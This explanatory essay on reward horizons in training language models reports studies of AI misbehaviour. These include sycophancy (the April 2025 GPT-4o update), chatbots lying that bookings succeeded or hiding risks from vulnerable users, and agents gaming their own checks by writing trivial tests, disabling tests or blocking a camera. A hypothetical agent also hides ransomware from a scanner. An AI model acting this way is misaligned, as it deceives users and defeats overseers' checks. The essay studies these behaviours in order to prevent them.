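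At the lengths Zhang reports, λ would have to be very close to 1. For the first token of a 23,000-token answer to get even a tenth of the final surprise directly, λ must be about 0.9999 per token. Treating a turn as a step helps, but may not be enough. Zhang mentions agents that took about 64 turns on average to repair software, and over that distance λ = 0.95 per turn leaves about 4 per cent of the surprise.

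Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.95 per turn for PPO, and γ = 0.9 in games, so each turn of delay multiplied a surprise by 0.855, leaving 21 per cent after ten turns. PPO did best of the methods they compared on sudoku but did poorly on Minesweeper, which they attributed to the difficulty of learning accurate value estimates. That fits the explanation above, but neither they nor Wang and Ammanabrolu varied λ alone, so these experiments don't show how much of the difference λ caused. GRPO has no value estimator and therefore no λ.

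### Signs that the discount is too strong

A fall in accuracy alongside a fall in answer length is a warning sign, especially on tasks that used to take many steps. Shorter answers alone are not a concern, since they may only have lost padding. An average over all tasks can hide the fall in accuracy when most of them are easy, so engineers should group the test tasks by how many turns or tokens a successful run needed before discounting began, and track each group separately. In AppWorld, the clearest warning would have come from the hard tasks, where the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate halved.

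The transcripts often show what the model has given up. It may stop reasoning early, omit formatting that the checker needs, or shorten the answer itself. An agent may declare a task complete after reading the relevant information but before making all the changes. Missing tags can also indicate a fault in the software. According to Ayoub and colleagues, verl, a widely used training library, discounts formatting rewards along with rewards for correct answers, which weakens the model's incentive to format long replies properly.

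An engineer can use the training records to check whether the discount favours short attempts before the model has lost any accuracy. The engineer takes the tasks on which every attempt succeeded and counts how often the shortest attempt had the highest average credit, then recalculates the credit with γ = 1 and counts again. A large difference between the two counts, like the one Ma and colleagues found, means that the discount strongly favours short attempts. This is harmful if the longer attempts contain turns that harder tasks will require.

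The most direct test is to train again with γ = 1, keeping the other settings the same and the total number of tokens similar. If success on long tasks recovers, the first discount was too strong. Ayoub and colleagues suggest finding a better value by repeatedly halving the range, raising γ when accuracy falls below that of the undiscounted run and lowering it when accuracy holds. They compare accuracy on the training problems, but for agents the comparison should include long held-out tasks, where a loss is most likely. If early mistakes persist at γ = 1 and the method uses a value estimator, the engineer can then raise λ without changing γ. If the agent instead repeats guesses or uses up its trials on a task it can already solve, a slightly lower γ may help.

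## Choosing how much of a conversation to reward

Chatbots learn much of their manner through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies, and the chatbot's reward comes from a model that predicts their preferences. The prompt may contain a long conversation, but the episode covers only the next reply. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a problem with a horizon of one step, where a step is a whole reply. Nothing that happens after the reply affects its reward, even if the user has to correct the answer or regrets following it.

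A rater can try to predict later effects, but this is often hard. For example, if a chatbot lacks the information to answer well, asking the user for details may be better than answering. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater can't tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply.

### A question that scores badly at first

Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, without saying whether it should keep punctuation and capital letters. The chatbot can guess and write the program at once, then revise it after the user comments, or it can ask first and then write the program. Either way, the chatbot replies twice.

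| | Guess, then revise | Ask, then write |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the first reply (out of 10) | 7 | 4 |
| Rating of the second reply (out of 10) | 7 | 9 |
| Chance that the user ends up with a suitable program | 40% | 90% |
| Expected reward if a suitable program earns 10 | 4 | 9 |

Training on single replies teaches the chatbot to guess, because a finished program looks more helpful than a question. Adding up the ratings of both replies still favours guessing, by 14 to 13. Asking is favoured only when the reward is for the final result.

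However, asking isn't always right. The user has to send an extra message to answer, and the first program might have been suitable anyway. With a penalty of 1 point for that message, asking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a suitable program by more than 10 percentage points.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored two real replies to a request for a program. One reply gave a program that removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for, and the other asked about the user's requirements. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the program higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of correctness, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question scored much higher when the reward included the next two or three turns.

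### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

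OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from that week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, adds more causes. The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

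The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The model also did well in a small user trial, as measured by button clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

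OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it collects and uses feedback, and would adjust training and instructions to discourage sycophancy. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

These accounts fit the view that single-reply ratings encourage flattery, but they don't establish how much each cause contributed. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither post describes an experiment that removes one change at a time. A longer episode might not have prevented the problem, because if users click thumbs-up on every flattering reply, adding up the clicks over a whole conversation also rewards flattery. A better signal would have to come from users who know how the advice turned out.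 *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) notes that companies rarely measure such outcomes and have trouble turning them into frequent training signals, while their commercial goals favour quick satisfaction.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Lang and colleagues were among the first to train language models on preferences between entire conversations. In their main test, a teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model. The teacher had no advance information about whether the student would learn better from discussion than from a lecture. A third language model repeatedly chose the better of two complete conversations, and the teacher learned from those choices.

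For comparison, they trained other teachers on a judge's choices between two replies at the same point in a conversation, with the judge considering how each reply was likely to affect the rest of the conversation. When the teachers had 3 billion parameters, the judge preferred the conversations of the one trained by multi-turn RLHF 82 per cent of the time, but with 770 million parameters this fell to 55 per cent. A method that compares the model's conversations with those of a slightly altered copy of itself did better, at over 90 per cent for the larger size and about 72 per cent for the smaller.

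In another comparison, the researchers gave single-reply training more information. They continued the conversation from each of the two replies to its end, and the judge compared the endings. Teachers trained this way still lost to multi-turn RLHF about 59 per cent of the time, according to a smaller judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that the comparisons go out of date because they reflect how the old policy would have continued. A clarifying question, for instance, becomes more valuable once the model has learned to use the answer. All the teachers, students and judges were language models, so the results show better conversations only by a model's standards.

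Wu and colleagues keep a separate reward for each reply but base it on the rest of the conversation. For a reply m, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^{*}(\text{conversation so far},\ m,\ \text{later turns})\right]$$

where R* scores the conversation as a whole. It adds a measure of task success to a judge's score for engagement, then subtracts a penalty for length. To estimate the average, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times, for a limited number of turns.

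Wu and colleagues trained the openly available Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. The share of mathematics problems solved rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent, and the share of working programs from 11 to 13 per cent. The average improvement of 18.5 per cent that they report is relative, and the absolute gains were small. On the third task, editing documents, they varied only the reward. Rewards that looked one to three turns ahead led to better documents and shorter conversations than three kinds of immediate reward, and longer windows generally did better. They considered two turns a good compromise between performance and the cost of simulation.

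In a study with human users, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant over at least eight turns. The model trained to look ahead raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original model. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the original model fell while those of the trained model rose. The study didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead. The document experiment with simulated users does isolate that effect.

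The trained model also asked too many questions. On a separate test of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training. It answered 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent. Some participants in the human study complained that it asked them to repeat what they had already said.

Later work suggests that the usefulness of a longer episode depends on the simulated user in it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant on conversations of up to five exchanges. Two judges scored each conversation at the end, and only the simulated user differed between copies. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, and another was the same model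 trained on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained one 58 per cent of the time.

The role-playing simulator was too cooperative and predictable, so the assistant learned to do well in conversations that real people seldom have. Its training reward still rose, but engineers can check for this problem by testing the assistant with a simulator that wasn't used in training. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse in this test, while the one trained with the realistic simulator maintained its performance. A larger role-playing model didn't help, but a larger simulator trained on real messages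 did.

Other researchers have also moved to learned simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator, freezes it, and rewards the assistant for completing tasks in whole conversations. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user also rates the assistant. Its ratings produced better assistants than an outside judge's did, with much less computation. The reward is the average rating over the turns of a conversation. A sum of positive ratings would reward the assistant for keeping people talking, much as a simulated walker given a survival bonus learned to stand still.

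### Asking after the outcome

A designer can also keep the conversation short and ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot can see which products have it. If the customer rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, the rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying.

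In RLHS, the customer decides what to buy, a simulation reveals whether the product has the feature, and then the customer gives a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so a false claim no longer improves the expected outcome. The chatbot can still affect the rating by influencing what the customer buys, as an adviser should.

Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit to the customer as −1 for a product without the feature and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Language models played the customers. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. Training on ratings given after the outcome lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised the average benefit to +0.18. When the chatbot's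 own, smaller model simulated the outcomes, the benefit was still +0.12.

They then tested two such chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the conversation from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the conversation again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
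|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why a company that collected only immediate ratings would have missed the difference. The participants were real people making imaginary purchases, and both chatbots had learned from simulated customers. The outcome was also unusually simple, since each product either had the required feature or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages may need more elaborate simulations.

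They also calculate how much a rater can miss by looking only N steps past the conversation. If each later step is worth between r_min and r_max to the user, stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here γ discounts the user's own future benefits. With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 at N = 0 (ordinary RLHF), about 1.1 at N = 20 and about 0.05 at N = 50. A user who cares more about the distant future has a higher γ and needs a longer wait.

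A user's next message can show how good the previous reply was. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) has the model reconsider its reply in light of that message. If the user complains that they wanted only a yes or a no, the model now finds the words of its long explanation less likely, and training discourages them. This method needs no simulator, but it uses only the next message. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from what users do afterwards, such as buying, returning or cancelling something. These actions can reveal dissatisfaction that messages hide, as when a customer politely thanks the chatbot and then buys nothing. The proposal is untested over long periods, and some of these signals arrive late.

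### The incentive to change the user

A system that earns reward from a person's later behaviour can raise its return by changing the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to like them if a system kept showing them to him. The first one earns −100 because Bob still dislikes it, and each later one earns +100 because his tastes have changed. If showing nothing earns 0, a system with a one-step episode does best by showing him nothing. With three steps and no discount, showing him conspiracy theories is better, because it earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. In an endless task, it is better whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

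A short horizon removes the reward for persuading Bob to believe conspiracy theories, but if he already believed them, a one-step system would keep supplying them. Carroll and colleagues also show that some kinds of influence are rewarded only over short horizons, so they consider the choice of horizon a useful but imperfect control.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, observed the effect in a simulation of recommended content. Simulated users with particular tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. The researchers compared a system trained for immediate engagement with one trained for total engagement over time. They asked how much users would have valued the chosen items with their original tastes, and with tastes developed under random recommendations.

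| Total value per simulated user | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement by moving users towards the predictable tastes. By users' original standards, their new choices had slightly negative value. Training for immediate engagement moved users in the same direction, but less far. The system in the last column was rewarded equally for all three measures. It produced somewhat less engagement but scored much higher on the other two. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a system would act on the incentive, so the study shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't measure how often it occurs among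 real users.

Language models can learn manipulation in much shorter conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One chatbot helped users book tickets with a faulty tool. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Another chatbot advised users who were unsure about doing something harmful. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to encourage this by leaving out the risks. The second case has the same structure as Bob's, although Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic.

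In a therapy setting where only some users were made easy to exploit, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the others suitable advice. This happened even when only 2 per cent of users were easy to exploit. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to talk people out of booking instead of lying to them.

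These conversations had only one or two exchanges, so manipulation doesn't require long episodes. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but training was too unstable at that length for this result to be conclusive. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve.

### Whose judgement to use, and when

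Before rewarding later judgements, a designer has to decide which version of the user should make them. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she is content with her diet, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request. Using only the earlier judgement can also harm the user. A therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of someone attached to unhealthy patterns of thought would go on encouraging those patterns, even if the person would otherwise have come to question them.

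Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of combining judgements made at different times. Each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. A designer therefore has to make this choice for each product and be able to defend it. Rewarding several judgements at once, as in the recommender study, reduces reliance on any one of them.

How long to wait before rating a reply depends on which consequence matters. A programmer can find out within minutes whether code runs, and a customer can discover a missing feature when a television arrives, but the effects of advice about diet may take years to appear. Many other things affect the person's health in those years, so the outcome is weak evidence about any single reply. Late ratings may also come mainly from people who still use the product. The average then leaves out those who left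 because of bad advice, just as masking leaves out unfinished replies. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait and the missing users, but the simulator's mistakes then affect what the chatbot learns.

Finally, the designer should ask whether the system could raise the score by persuasion alone. Persuasion can influence a user's satisfaction, loyalty and approval, but not whether a television has 8K resolution or a program passes a test. *Learning through Discernment* therefore recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. But approval based on outcomes, even checkable ones, can bring back multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one.

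If the system can influence the only available score, the designer can compare that score with an independent measure of benefit on a sample of conversations. In the RLHS simulation, this comparison would have shown a rating of 0.97 but a benefit of −0.71. The sample should include enough lonely, dependent or easily persuaded people for the designer to report their results separately, because harm to 2 per cent of users barely changes an overall average.

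## Shortening the horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. With a long horizon, a chatbot gets credit for a question that proves useful two messages later, but an agent also gets credit for an early action that sets up a later hack, such as weakening the check that will grade its work. The further ahead rewards count, the more an agent can gain from such preparation.

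Suppose a coding agent can disable a difficult test on turn 5, and a program runs the remaining tests on turn 50. Passing earns a reward of 1, and disabling the test raises the agent's chance of passing from 50 to 100 per cent. With γ = 0.99 per turn, the later reward has a weight of 0.64 on turn 5, so disabling the test adds 0.32 to the expected return. If a reviewer finds the edit odd and subtracts 0.05, the agent still gains from it. With γ = 0.9, disabling the test adds only 0.004, and with γ = 0 it adds nothing, so the reviewer's small penalty is enough to discourage the edit. But a lower γ also reduces credit for honest preparation, such as reading the specification on turn 5.

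In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to credit honest preparation but not hacks. Their paper, *MONA*, calls the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training ignores all later rewards, as with γ = 0. Instead, an overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task. Training adds this judgement, called approval, to the action's own reward. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but training encourages only the preparations that the overseer expects to help.

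### Single-step and multi-step hacks

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user and receives a thumbs-up. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return. Disabling a test, for example, earns nothing until the agent submits faulty code that the test would have caught. A step here ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so it may be a whole reply or program.

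Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks harder to detect than single-step ones. An agent with ten steps has many more possible strategies than an agent with one, and it can use the early steps to make later evaluations less reliable. It can also reach situations that no person has seen, where nobody knows whether a high reward reflects good work. Designers usually fix reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, which fails if they can't recognise the hack. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks even when designers can't recognise them.

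### The objective and the theorem

For an action a in state s at step t, ordinary training and MONA reinforce different quantities:

$$\text{ordinary training:}\quad r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward for the action and r^A is the overseer's approval. In practice a single rating may combine the two. The change to the software is small. The program runs complete episodes as usual, cuts each into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and then applies an ordinary update.

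*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the method, distinguishes two ways training can teach foresight. In ordinary training, foresight comes from optimisation, which finds early actions that lead to later rewards, including actions nobody thought of. With MONA, it comes only from the overseer's ratings, so a plan the overseer doesn't understand gets no credit for its later success.

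A theorem describes how shortening the horizon changes the agent's incentives. Its proof uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. According to an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, in a diagram with one decision, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a reward that counts towards its score.

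In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, that state affects the one after it, and each state affects a reward that counts towards the objective for that action. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every later state and reward until the end of the episode. Under MONA, it has a control incentive only over the action's immediate result, the action's own reward, and the approval. Later states still depend on the action, but the agent has no control incentive over them because their rewards don't count towards the objective for that action.

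Approval is on the list, so the agent still has an incentive to make its action look better to the overseer than it is. The proof assumes that approval doesn't depend on later events. If the overseer waits to see what happens, the diagram needs an arrow from later states to the approval, and the incentive to control those states returns. The theorem covers only what training rewards, not whether the trained model looks ahead.

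Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imagined agent that has to make money using a computer. It discovers that it can email ransomware, which a program that scans outgoing code then catches. If the designers penalise the agent for the scanner's alarms in ordinary training, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it will help with the task, and this holds even if the overseer doesn't know that compression defeats the scanner.

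### Writing tests, then code

The main experiment with a language model simulates people relying on an AI system to help evaluate its own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, was given programming problems in plain English. For each problem, it first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program to pass them. The problems came from an extended and corrected version of a public collection, with 649 used for training and 500 for evaluation.

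A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The rating instructions didn't include coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests checked. The program then received a reward equal to the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program.

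A simplified example, without the length penalty, shows why ordinary training favours easy tests:

| | Varied tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests, after weighting | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Return with γ = 1 | 0.69 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the whole return, so easy tests score 0.39 higher than varied tests. MONA credits that step only with the rating of the tests, so varied tests score 0.01 higher. Both methods reward the coding step in the same way because it is last.

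Gemini already wrote good code for problems like these, so it would have had little to learn. Farquhar and colleagues therefore told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. Without this instruction, ordinary training still produced the hack, while the model trained with MONA avoided it but learned nothing new.

After 300 to 400 training updates, both models were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The ordinarily trained model's tests used only single words or empty strings, while the MONA model's tests included whole sentences, single letters and a blank space.

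By about 500 updates, the ordinarily trained model was hacking, and its hacking was obvious. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. The length penalty probably encouraged the hack, since omitting that call saves eight characters, or 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary model settled into repeating one test and writing programs that returned a constant.

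Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved higher measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests not used in training. A team that tracked only the measured reward would have chosen the wrong model. Both methods used the same ratings, so the difference came from how far back each method passed reward. Rating each step separately wasn't enough to prevent the hack, because ordinary training still passed the program's reward back to the test-writing step. Models tried the hack during training under both methods, so MONA didn't avoid it merely because its models never found it.

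In episode 43 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA model didn't write easy tests anyway. If the rater judged only correctness, ten copies of an easy test would score as well as ten varied tests and be shorter to write. Lindner answered that training would then favour neither, and the result would depend on the model's initial habits. He thought the rater in the experiment probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions. The team didn't try a rater that judged correctness alone. Lindner considers a slightly biased rater a fair stand-in for a person who can't evaluate tests well but finds ten identical ones strange. On this account, MONA needs an overseer who rates preparation for a hack at least slightly below honest work.

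MONA also prevented multi-step hacking in an experiment where a language model had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality.

### A camera and two boxes

The language model experiments had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a grid world to study longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

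An intended solution that takes 10 steps has a return of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, while a hack that takes 25 steps has a return of 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Ordinary training therefore favours the hack, even though the agent has to spend several steps moving a box to the camera before it gains anything.

To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed an expert policy that pushes in one box by the shortest route. The approval for a move was the return that this expert would get if it took over afterwards. The expert would get 0.92 if it needed eight more steps and 0.93 if it needed seven, so a move towards the intended solution earned slightly more approval. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the expert would never push in a second box.

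The researchers then varied how many steps of reward counted before approval took over, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary training). With accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box even at a horizon of 1. As the horizon grew, the agent hacked the reward first from starting positions where doing so took few steps, and eventually from all of them.

They also added random noise to the approval to represent an overseer who makes mistakes. With very noisy approval, the agent failed at short horizons, pushed in one box at intermediate ones and hacked at long ones. It failed at short horizons because one step of progress changes the approval by only 0.01, which even modest noise can hide. A longer horizon can include the reward for the box itself. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval. More noise raised the shortest workable horizon but hardly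 changed the horizon at which hacking began, so the range of safe horizons narrowed.

The safe range also depends on how difficult the hack is. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't calculate this limit and has to guess cautiously.

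Like the end of an episode, a fixed horizon stops later rewards from having a direct influence. If the horizon is longer than one step, they can still have an indirect influence. With a five-step horizon, for example, an action on step 10 is trained on rewards up to step 14. But the agent's action on step 14 is trained on rewards up to step 18, and that affects what the agent on step 10 can expect. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably less dangerous than optimising for all the rewards, but they say the effect is hard to predict.

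These results came from exact calculations, which are possible on such a small board. The team also trained neural networks with PPO, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data they released. The ordinarily trained agent hacked 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The agent trained with MONA never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

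In another test, training began with a policy that always hacked. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because an agent that always hacked at the start can't have stopped for lack of opportunity.

### When approval depends on outcomes

If an overseer's approval of an action includes the later reward, an action that prepares a hack gets credit for the hack's success, as in ordinary training. This can happen when the overseer waits to see what the action leads to, which might seem to make its approval more reliable.

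Farquhar and colleagues tested a less obvious version of this in the loan task. They had a frozen model, which training no longer changes, carry out the later step, and used the reward it obtained as approval for the agent's first step. This resembles decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* for agents that can influence their own feedback. Freezing the model prevents the agent from cooperating with a later version of itself that is also learning. But the agent quickly learned to exploit the frozen model's fixed behaviour, and multi-step hacking returned.

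The same thing could happen in the test-writing task. Suppose a frozen model writes a program that passes every easy test but only 60 per cent of varied tests. If this score is used as the approval for the tests, easy tests get a reward of 1 and varied tests get 0.6. Training then favours easy tests, even if the frozen model learns nothing and doesn't intend to cheat. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge whether the plan seems good without using the result.

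Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts whether the action will help the agent finish the task | Excludes good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
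| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task and uses the reward obtained | The agent may lead the overseer to complete a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Training rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary training |

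They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models. It also explains why they have reservations about asking for ratings after a simulated outcome, as Liang and colleagues did for shopping advice. Such ratings can correct a misleading sales pitch, which is a single-step hack, but also bring outcomes back into the reward.

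Filan pointed out that more foresight can make an overseer less safe. An overseer who doesn't foresee the hack gives it no credit, and one who fully understands it disapproves. But an overseer may correctly predict a high reward without seeing how the agent will get it. For example, an agent might set up a company, and the overseer might foresee large profits but not the fraud behind them. Lindner agreed that approval would fail in this case but thought it less likely than either complete ignorance or full understanding.

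### Remaining hacks and lost strategies

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, models sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. This takes only one step because the model already has the tests. It happened under both methods, but more often with ordinary training. The length penalty helped suppress it because such programs are long. Sycophancy is another example, and it arises in RLHF on single replies, which Lindner points out is already much like MONA.

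The case for MONA therefore depends on single-step hacks being easier to find and less harmful than multi-step ones. A designer can make this more likely by keeping the steps short. According to Farquhar and colleagues, a step should be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and well below the size at which it could do unacceptable damage. A weak agent might safely take long steps, but the safe length for a very capable one may be short and hard to determine.

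The method also gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, the overseer may not be able to tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is a discovery or a hack.

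Filan thinks the loss might be smaller than this example suggests. Commentators found move 37 strange but didn't dismiss it, and a strong player who could explore the next ten moves might approve of many surprising ideas. Filan proposes training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects agents trained with MONA to surpass their overseers in many fields, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of.

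Two theorems support the claim that MONA can improve on its overseer. If the approval for each action equals the return an expert would get by taking over at the next step, then an agent that optimises perfectly does at least as well as the expert from every state. This is because the agent always picks the action that would be best if the expert took over next, which can't be worse than the expert's own choice. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. But both results measure performance by the same reward used to define approval, so they show that MONA needn't perform badly by that measure, not that it behaves as the designer wanted.

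A short horizon does not always lead to safer or weaker behaviour. As with a low discount factor, an agent that counts only the next reward can earn a higher total than one that looks a little further ahead. It may also set up a multi-step hack by accident, if the setup happens to earn an immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, but the possibility prevents them from proving that MONA rules out hacks longer than its horizon.

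### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that training agents only on immediate feedback would have major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. In ordinary training, the designer only has to recognise a good outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. If an agent sends an email, for example, the designer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent. An overseer who has to judge the email immediately must predict the reply. AlphaGo's designers needed only a rule for deciding who had won. Ngo thinks the program would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move.

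Ngo also shows that every approval scheme has an equivalent in ordinary training. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, the equivalent reward is

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

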